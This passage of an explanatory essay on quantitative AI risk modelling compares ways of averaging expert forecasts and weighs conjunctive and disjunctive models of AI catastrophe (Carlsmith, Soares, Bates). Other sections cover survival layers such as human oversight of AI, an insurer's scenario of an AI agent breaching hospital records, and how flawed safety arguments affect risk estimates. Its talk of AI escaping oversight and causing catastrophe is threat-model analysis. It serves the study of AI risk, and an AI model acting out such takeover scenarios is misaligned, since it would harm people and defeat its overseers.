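A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, though not on the prize, argued for the ordinary mean. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both come up heads. One coin is fair. The other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with an ordinary mean of 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you should take the bet, because you would gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

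The author replied that both averages were only partial summaries of the full distribution, and slightly preferred the geometric mean. Other commenters noted that the geometric mean has a decent record for combining forecasts from different people. One quoted a forecasting researcher who usually favours the geometric mean of odds, and who recommends it for pooling people's considered forecasts but recommends the ordinary mean for averaging over models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

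The simulated risks look much more like the second case. Bates presents them as different worlds we might be living in, and only one can be ours. The ordinary mean is then the right figure for a bet or an expected loss. It would be better to compare the Future Fund's 15% with 9.65%, or with 17.3% if each person's answers stay together, than with 1.6%.

But the objection doesn't affect Bates's main point, which was that no average is enough. In the comments, the author gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then you learn that one electrician in the area did such bad work that his houses have a 50% chance of fire, while the others have a 1% chance. You would want to rewire or sell the house if he had wired it, and could mostly stop worrying if he hadn't, so you would first find out who did the wiring. The 10% average doesn't show that this is the most useful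 thing to learn.

The survey supports this point less strongly than the house example does, because it asked each person for a single probability. One respondent might say 50% because they think success depends on luck that nobody can predict. Another might say 50% because they think the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible, and that research will soon show which. The survey records both answers identically. The finding that about half of simulated worlds have a risk below 3% therefore describes a mixture of people's opinions, not a 50% chance of discovering that the risk is that low.

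### What a good sensitivity report shows

The report should first identify which inputs matter, using a test that accounts for inputs acting in combination. Jackson and colleagues suggest recalculating Shapley values with different experts' estimates. If the inputs stay in the same order of importance, the model is at least internally coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world. If the conclusion changes across plausible input values, the modeller shouldn't present a single figure as the finding.

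Modellers should also report whether changing an input would change the decision. The insurer would hold the same reserve for a loss of $95 million as for one of $105 million, so it can ignore the uncertainty about clicks. The 36% threshold for the AI agent's success rate is much more useful, because the insurer can use it to work out when it would need a larger reserve. A modeller who doesn't know what decision the model is for can at least publish the spreadsheet, as Bates did, so that readers can try their own thresholds.

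Finally, the report should say what is most worth learning next. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes identifying the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper bound on the risk, and the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. Bates compared the simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%, and concluded that research on containing a misbehaving AI would be especially informative.

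Further research is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. Suppose a government would stop the flu experiments if the risk of a pandemic exceeded one in a million per laboratory per year. Every value in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is at least 100 times that limit, so narrowing the range would make no difference. Fouchier's estimate is about 33,000 times lower than the limit. The government should spend its research money on finding out how well the safety precautions work.

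## Model structure and how it shapes the answer

Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed so widely because they put different numbers into the same model. People who agree on the numbers can also reach opposite conclusions if they use different models, and testing the inputs won't reveal this.

A homeowner assumes that a burglar has to get past both a gate and a dog to break in. She gives him a 30% chance of getting past the gate and a 50% chance of getting past the dog, treats the two as independent, and gets a 15% risk of a break-in. She then tries values from 10% to 50% for the gate and from 30% to 70% for the dog, and the risk stays between 3% and 35%. But she has forgotten that the dog sleeps by the back door, so a burglar who fails at the gate can still try to get past the dog. He needs to get past only one of them, so the same inputs give a risk of 65%. The same ranges now give 37% to 85%,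 which doesn't overlap with the original range.

A missing part is just as hard to find. If the homeowner has also forgotten an unlocked window, the model has no input for it, so varying the inputs won't reveal the omission.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's parts and how they connect. Jackson and colleagues report that experts haven't agreed on which structure suits which kind of AI risk. They advise modellers to think hard about structure early, because the choice is difficult to revisit.

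### Six steps to catastrophe, or six steps to survival

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe happens only if every step happens. If there are six steps and each has a 60% probability given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

Now suppose that humanity survives only if six steps all succeed, again with a 60% chance each. Humanity then has a 4.7% chance of surviving, so the probability of catastrophe is 95.3%. This is a disjunctive model of catastrophe, because a failure at any one of the six steps is enough to cause it.

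| Probability of each step | Catastrophe, if it needs all six steps | Catastrophe, if survival needs all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

Someone who doesn't know what to think about any of the steps will probably choose numbers near 50%, and then the answer depends almost entirely on the form of the model. Carlsmith's probabilities range from 40% to 95%, but their product is the same as if each of the six steps were 61%.

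Rewording a model doesn't change its form. Carlsmith's appendix includes a positive version of his argument, about how things could go well, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The model is the same, because humanity is still safe if any one of the six steps fails. The two right-hand columns of the table describe different worlds, because they differ in whether one event out of six is enough to save humanity or enough to cause a catastrophe.

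### Soares's case against Carlsmith's form

Nate Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from the form of his model. Soares argued that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He thought it striking that 5% was close to the geometric mean of the two. This is weak evidence, since anyone with good reasons to put the risk at about 5% would have given the same number.

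Using a three-step version of the model from Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% risk of catastrophe. He then filled in the six-step version off the cuff and got about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the longer chain had lowered his estimate.

Soares wanted Carlsmith to also consider a conjunctive account of survival. As an illustration, he supposed that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that is competent about alignment (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

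Carlsmith replied that the weak point was the claim that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the overall risk falls from 77.5% to about 54%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% and listed many more conditions for avoiding it. He argued that governments must not act erratically in ways that stop a careful group from succeeding, and that researchers must foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it. He also thought the organisation that builds AGI must tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and must not leak the technology.

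He called this a toy model and admitted that some conditions could make up for others. He also admitted that the conditions were correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. But he thought they were correlated mainly through general human incompetence, such as the US government's handling of COVID-19, and if so, the correlation is little reason for optimism.

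Soares's list assumes that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, a premise that a commenter noticed he had left out. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons for believing it, including how quickly Go programs surpassed the best human players. Those reasons may be good, but Carlsmith treated the same question as a separate step and gave it a 40% probability. A reader could vary every item on Soares's list without learning how much the conclusion depends on this premise.

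### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares was applying an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made in 2016 about an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages of the race, from an early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each.

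By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy after this kind of forecast and identified three mistakes behind it. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages came true. They also treat optional stages as required. Trump never needed Silver's sixth stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Finally, people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look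 unlikely by adding stages.

To see how much updating can matter, suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and disaster. Society is equally likely to be competent, in which case each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing, or incompetent, in which case each has a 90% chance. Before anything happens, each safeguard has a 55% chance of failing, and multiplying the three 55% chances together gives 17%. But a failure is evidence of incompetence. After one failure, the chance that the next safeguard fails is 77%, and after two it is 87%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.87 ≈ 37%, more than twice as high.

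Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so he avoided the crude version of this mistake. It is harder to tell whether he updated far enough. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising step 5, because a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be a sign that people can't contain it.

Pessimists can commit the same fallacy. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, one character argues that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than humans, and that people won't handle them all correctly on the first try. The other asks why this isn't a multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 steps has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 29%. A 90% chance overall would require about 99.6% for each step, which sounds absurdly confident. But one good method might handle most of the changes together, just as a program that has learned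 to draw hands doesn't need to solve an entirely separate problem to draw birds.

Long lists of routes to disaster can mislead too, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined risk of 40%. Rounding each chance up to 10% seems like a modest change, but it raises the combined risk to 65%.

### When breaking a claim into steps helps

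Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, as a commenter on the dialogue pointed out. The errors come from unnecessary steps and poor conditioning, so Yudkowsky went too far when he advised people not to use this style of reasoning at all.

Yudkowsky's evidence was also thin. Besides Silver's forecast, he cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none nearly as likely. Kaufman also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another participant recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. This is only one person's memory, but those forecasters could learn from how their forecasts turned out.

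Still, Kaufman's estimate shows how hard it is to condition well. By one commenter's reading, he gave himself about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make later steps, such as inventing a way to revive people, more likely. Kaufman would have had to make similar adjustments for dozens of steps.

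People can also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Suppose a thief has to pick ten locks in a row, with a 90% chance of opening each. He sounds likely to succeed, but if the locks are independent, his chance of opening all ten is only about 35%. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people make this mistake. In ordinary life, a thief who has opened nine locks is probably good at picking locks, so people may be sensibly used to expecting him to open the next one, and carry that expectation over to an unusual problem where the locks are independent.

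Carlsmith argued in his defence that some arguments really are conjunctive. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument "at the joints" and giving any common cause its own step. For Trump, that might have meant estimating how likely he was to be a very good campaigner. Carlsmith also thought that AI risk had about three separate parts however anyone described it: powerful AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be difficult, and people have to fail to cope.

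Breaking a claim into steps is most useful when people have evidence about the steps but none about the whole. The insurer had tests of whether staff clicked on fraudulent emails and laboratory trials for reaching patient records. Nobody had watched an AI agent carry out an entire attack on a hospital, so a single estimate of the whole attack would have left both sets of evidence unused. The method is least useful when every step is a guess about the same underlying question, such as how competent humanity is.

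### Letting alignment race catastrophe

Carlsmith's model also leaves out the order of events. It estimates the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2070, but it doesn't separately model the possibility that researchers solve alignment first. In 2023 Bates, whose survey supplied the simulation in the previous section, rebuilt the model to include that possibility.

How a model treats timing can change its answer. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and a solution to alignment is equally likely to come in 2045, 2060 or 2075. In a model that uses only the middle dates, alignment arrives five years too late, so the risk is 100%. But there are nine equally likely pairs of dates, and alignment comes first in three of them, so a model that uses all the dates puts the risk at two-thirds.

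Bates's survey looked much like this. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median for alignment was 2060, but about a fifth of the responses put alignment first. Bates ran thousands of simulated races between an out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and a complete solution to alignment. The probabilities of Carlsmith's steps stayed fixed at their averages, so that only the new structure could change the result. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. (One sentence in the essay calls this an increase, but the figures show a fall.)

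Much of the one-third drop in the estimated probability of an AI disaster comes from other disasters happening first in the model, so overall risk doesn't fall by a third. The new model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice, because respondents who gave a low probability to people losing control of AI may have done so because they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

Bates didn't claim that the new model was better overall and listed several ways in which it was worse:

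- It makes time the limit on progress in alignment, when the real limit might be money or expertise.
- It treats alignment as something researchers solve all at once, when they may do it in stages.
- It can't account for governments speeding up or slowing down research. Carlsmith's model can't either, but it is abstract enough to avoid making a specific prediction that turns out to be wrong.
- It is much more complicated, which makes it harder to maintain.

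Bates also found it inelegant to force time into a chain of probabilities, because modelling textbooks advise against it. The extra complexity was worthwhile for a question with a deadline. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in the new model, and a reader can't get such a result from Carlsmith's six numbers.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise their model around the ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. They describe four:

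- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy it.

They treat these as layers of protection. Writing T, C, A and O for the four, the probability of doom is

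P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on the paper, praises it for starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could prevent this. This approach may well help people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. Doom still requires every layer to fail, so the model is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's, and Soares's objection applies to it as well.

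Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises the model for being linear. The model resembles the "Swiss cheese" models that safety researchers use, in which an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Those models work well for layers like border closures and handwashing during a pandemic, because closing a border doesn't prevent people from washing their hands. Grossi argues that the layers of defence against AI depend more on each other. For example, the best way to oversee a powerful AI may be to use another powerful AI, which works only if people know how to align one.

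Grossi reasons that if half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed. The risk of doom then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third type of oversight depends on a successful ban, and all three types are equally likely, the risk rises to 10.4%.

The point about overlap is sound, but these numbers are poorly supported. Even if aligned AI guarantees good oversight, AI oversight may still be possible without alignment, because an older, weaker system might catch a dangerous one. Cappelen and colleagues defined the 50% for oversight as the chance that it works after alignment has failed, so a careful reader would already have allowed for the overlap. Grossi has instead found a reason to expect people to estimate that number carelessly, which is also Yudkowsky's complaint about conditioning.

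Grossi's argument about unknown layers is stronger. The paper suggests adding a layer for other survival stories. If that layer also gets a 50% chance, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many stories belong there, so Grossi concludes that the model can't support a specific figure or even a range, only an estimate that depends on what people assume about the unknown stories.

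He also points out that trying one protection can weaken another. Suppose governments ban research on powerful AI, funding for safety work disappears, and somebody builds the AI anyway. Oversight will then be worse than if governments had never tried a ban. The model treats a failed ban the same as no attempt at all.

A government deciding whether to attempt a ban would want the model to separate a failed ban from no ban at all. In an invented example, technical barriers, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working, so the risk is 12.5% if no ban is attempted. If governments attempt a ban that has a 20% chance of working, and a failed ban lowers oversight's chance to 30%, the attempt raises the risk to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14%. If the ban has a 50% chance of working, the attempt instead cuts the risk to 8.75%.

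### How much detail a model can carry

Adding parts to a model to answer every structural criticism quickly increases the number of values that may need to be estimated. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of possible correlations from 10 to 45. Bayesian networks can grow even faster. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

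Each new part also needs an estimate, and small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. The insurer's 20% estimate of the chance that an AI agent reaches the patient records came from five trials of the whole task. Its analysts could split the task into five stages and ask experts for the chance of success at each one. That would look more thorough, but it would replace a poor measurement with five guesses. The guesses would have to average about 72% per stage to match the trials. If the experts said 65% for every stage, the expected loss would fall from $100 million to $58 million, and at 80% it would rise to $164 million.

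Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of complexity because, when data are sparse, a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy and depend heavily on unsupported assumptions. A coarser model may be more stable and easier to understand.

A model can also be too coarse to help. If the insurer used a single probability for the whole attack, it couldn't compare staff training with better backups. A sensible rule is to add a part only when somebody has evidence about it or could make a decision that affects it.

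### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Most current risk models describe one attack against one set of defences. Real attackers change tactics when something fails, and defenders respond, sometimes within the same attack. Both sides also change their methods from month to month, so a single attack path may not represent a whole year, let alone several.

The insurer's register of assumptions has this weakness. The insurer used it to predict that better backups would halve the annual loss to $50 million. The AI agent reaches hospital records in 40 break-ins a year, and with the new backups only 10 hospitals would be unable to restore them. But the criminals could start threatening to publish the records instead. If half of the other 30 hospitals paid $3 million each to prevent this, the loss would be $95 million. The insurer could test every value for backup quality and never discover that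 the criminals had another way to get paid.

Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could add time steps, rules for how defenders respond, or feedback between attack and defence. Bayesian networks need extensions to represent feedback, because their arrows can't form a loop. Modellers could also use agent-based models, which simulate many attackers and defenders reacting to one another. All of these add parameters and uncertainty. The alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often, but workshop participants worried that the field lacks the people and money to keep up.

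### Tests for structure

A reviewer can begin by setting the probability of one step to zero and asking whether the resulting risk estimate is believable. If Carlsmith's probability of strong incentives to build APS systems is zero, his model gives zero risk, even though someone might still build one out of curiosity. Soares's list has the opposite problem. Read strictly, it implies that a single leak from the organisation building AGI makes ruin certain, which is hard to believe.

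The modeller can next vary the number of steps, giving one group of experts the six-step version and a similar group the three-step version. If the groups' answers differ a lot, as Soares's two answers did, the number of steps is affecting the result, and the modeller should publish both answers.

Experts can condition their estimates better by writing a paragraph about how the earlier steps came true before they estimate the next one. An expert who has just described how AI did a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions may think differently about whether people could stop it from doing more. If the same explanation appears repeatedly in these paragraphs, it should probably be a separate step in the model.

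The modeller should put a rough range of years on each step and on anything that could prevent it, to help show whether the outcome depends on which comes first. If the ranges overlap, the order could change the answer, and a chain without dates may be the wrong structure.

For every safeguard, the modeller should also ask someone who knows the attackers how those attackers would respond once it is installed. One conversation with a ransom negotiator might have been enough for the insurer to find the $45 million missing from its model.

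Finally, someone who disagrees with the conclusion should build a rival model from scratch, because a critic who changes only the numbers accepts the structure. Soares wrote his three conditions for survival in a few lines, and they led Carlsmith to ask whether humanity needed all three. Carlsmith's own six steps would not have led him to that question.

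## Stated limitations and the chance that the analysis is wrong

A modeller who has tested the inputs and the structure will still have gaps, because the money ran out or the evidence doesn't exist. Modellers usually admit this in a paragraph near the end of the report. The insurer's analysts might write, "These estimates are uncertain, and readers should interpret them with caution." Readers learn nothing from this, because it is true of every risk model.

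A more useful version would be: "Our figure for how often an AI agent reaches patient records comes from five laboratory trials of last year's AI. Newer AI is probably better at reaching them, so our expected loss of $100 million is probably too low. If the true figure is 40% instead of 20%, the expected loss would be $200 million, which is more than the $180 million reserve." The reader knows what the gap is, which way the error probably goes, roughly how big it could be, and what it means for the reserve.

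Medical researchers' advice on reporting limitations applies equally well to risk models. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* recommends giving the direction and magnitude of any bias, and putting the one or two main limitations in the abstract. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, also ask researchers to describe alternative approaches and what they did to reduce the limitations.

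Ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) examined 300 biomedical papers for *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* and found that 27% mentioned no limitations and only 5% mentioned one in the abstract. Of the papers that mentioned limitations, 84% didn't temper their conclusions to account for them. Papers with industry support also listed fewer limitations, even after the researchers adjusted for study type, quality and size. A short list of limitations from a company therefore isn't good evidence that its analysis has few problems.

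Lathrop and colleagues distinguish between limits in knowledge, data and analysis. They say that these limits are typically unavoidable even in the best cases, and that the analyst's job is to examine them and explain to decision makers what they imply.

| Limit | Gap | Likely error | What it means for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody knows how many novices could attack a hospital with AI's help | The loss would be $250 million if 60 novice groups joined in | Cap the cover or hold a larger reserve |
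| Data | The AI agent's success rate comes from five trials | The loss would be $200 million if the true rate were 40% | Pay for more trials before fixing the reserve |
| Analysis | Criminals in the model never change tactics | Better backups might save $5 million a year, not $50 million | Don't cut the reserve when hospitals install backups |

The separation is useful because the remedies differ. More trials would improve the data but wouldn't reveal that criminals could threaten to publish the records. When analysts can't tell whether an error makes the estimate too high or too low, as the Lewis panel couldn't with the *Reactor Safety Study*, they should say so and give a range.

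A limitation can also disappear when other people summarise the work. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator. In 2008 two physicists concluded that black holes made by the LHC would pose "no risk of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". A CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof" that the LHC was safe.

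### Errors that nobody has noticed

A list of limitations can't include mistakes the modeller doesn't know about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much such mistakes matter when the calculated risk is tiny. A calculated probability is the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might not be.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

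P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

Writing each term as a product of conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's chain, gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The expert's report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000000101,

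or about one in ten million. That is roughly a hundred times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for both of the reviewer's numbers, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

About 99% of the risk in this example comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The total would fall by only 1% if the expert spent another year on the model and lowered its estimate to one in a trillion, but by almost half if a second team checked the argument and halved the chance of a flaw.

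The same applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. P(X | A) is then zero, but the total probability is still about one in ten million. Johnson reports that CERN instructed its officials to say that the probability of an LHC disaster was zero rather than very small. In such cases, Lathrop and colleagues ask whether the analysts have dismissed any event as too unlikely when that judgement depends on critical assumptions.

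### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance of a flaw. For the risk that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's theory of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies. It requires estimates of their positions, speeds and masses, and a decision about whether to include the other planets. The calculations produce the probability. A theory or model only needs to be adequate for the job, so Newton's theory can be good enough even though Einstein's is more accurate.

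If the calculations are equally likely to be right whatever the theory and model, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

With values of 99%, 95% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 94% chance of being sound.

Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind of failure:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, so the theory was inadequate.
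- American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.
- NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Studies in several fields have estimated how often careful work is wrong. One estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in around 88% of them,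 which is relevant to AI risk because a model may well be a spreadsheet.

These rates don't measure the chance that a given risk analysis reaches the wrong answer. Retraction rates leave out flaws that nobody notices, and many small errors don't change a conclusion. Johnson uses the figures to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC's safety assessment is in error. The 1 in 10 is hard to defend as the chance of a serious flaw, because it comes from the finding that 11% of statistical results contained errors, and most of those were slips in rounding or copying.

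The history of the LHC safety argument, which Johnson also tells, seems to be better evidence. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN argued in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but stopped relying on that argument after a pioneer of the theory behind it questioned it in 2004. The 2008 paper used several other arguments instead. CERN had lost or abandoned two arguments in five years, although neither episode showed that the LHC was dangerous.

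Anyone can check Carlsmith's 2021 calculation in a minute, so nearly all the doubt is about his theory and model. The calculation mattered a great deal in Bates's simulation, because the headline figure of 1.6% depended on which average Bates used.

### Doubt can lower an estimate too

Suppose an AI risk model gives a 5% probability of catastrophe, and a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is flawed. The reviewer's overall estimate of the risk then depends on how likely catastrophe would be if the model is flawed.

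| Risk if the model is flawed | Contribution if sound (70%) | Contribution if flawed (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The overall risk estimate is a weighted average of the model's figure and the figure the reviewer would use without the model. Doubt about the model moves the estimate towards the second figure, whether that is higher or lower. So if the model's figure is 5%, the chance that the model is wrong is not in itself a reason to think the risk is higher.

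Allowing for the chance that an analysis is wrong raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any fallback estimate is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point and add that doubt lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason. For example, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If his reasoning has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 50% in that case, the total falls to about 95%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises from 0.01% to about 5%, roughly a 500-fold increase.

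Reviewers also need to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If they have already raised Carlsmith's 5% estimate to allow for routes that bypass one of his six steps, they shouldn't raise it again for the same routes.

### The risk if the argument fails is a guess

An obvious objection is that nobody knows P(X | not A), so the formula replaces a careful calculation with a made-up number. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give this probability for the LHC.

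Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, makes a strong version of this complaint about longtermism. He objects to people who defend an implausible claim about the far future by giving it a 1% probability without new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to make it important. Anyone could do this with any claim. One of his examples is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which he would probably give less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. A reviewer who sets P(X | not A) at 1% because "you can't rule it out" is doing much the same thing, and could condemn almost any experiment this way.

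But ignoring the second term is also a guess. Anyone who accepts the report's figure of one in a billion assumes either that the argument can't be flawed or that the risk would still be one in a billion if it were. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticises, argued in reply to the post that refusing to assign a probability effectively gives the possibility zero weight.

A reviewer can also ask how low the risk would have to be if the safety argument were flawed, instead of choosing a value for it. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so the total risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume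 a risk that low without a substantive argument.

That conclusion is less well supported than the method. In their example of a one-in-a-billion report, they put the risk given a flaw at 0.1%, which would pass this test. Still, the calculation shows that physicists need to argue that a disaster would be very unlikely even if the main safety argument were wrong.

The fallback doesn't have to come from nowhere, either. It should be the estimate a reasonable person would give if they had never seen the argument, and rival models are one source for it. If an AI risk model gives 5% and two rivals built on different structures give 1% and 20%, a reviewer could use both in turn and report totals of 3.8% and 9.5%. (Whether such figures should guide policy at all is a separate question.)

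Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it, and the two tiny risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Their argument might raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

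### Kent's audit of the collider arguments

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had already examined the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this shouldn't happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, yet the Moon and the stars have survived.

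Both groups used that evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Dar and colleagues put it below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Busza and colleagues ended up with several bounds, from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions. Both groups at first said the bounds were reassuring on their own. Kent (2003) tested that claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, setting the theoretical reasons aside.

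An upper bound limits how high a risk could be but doesn't estimate its actual size. The evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory predicted. But someone who relies only on the bound has to ask whether they would still go ahead if the risk were that high.

Kent multiplied the upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. He thought it clear that no government would authorise a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it by arguing that people are normally averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. By the same calculation, an AI developer who claimed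 that its system had at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would be accepting up to 8,000 expected deaths.

Kent then compared the reassurances with the numbers. Dar and colleagues had said it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 in 100 million for each ten-year run. Over 50 million such runs, the bounds add up to 1, so they didn't rule out a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. Busza and colleagues had first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

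In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how they had gone wrong. By their calculation, if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival looks very reassuring. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving (e⁻¹). Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

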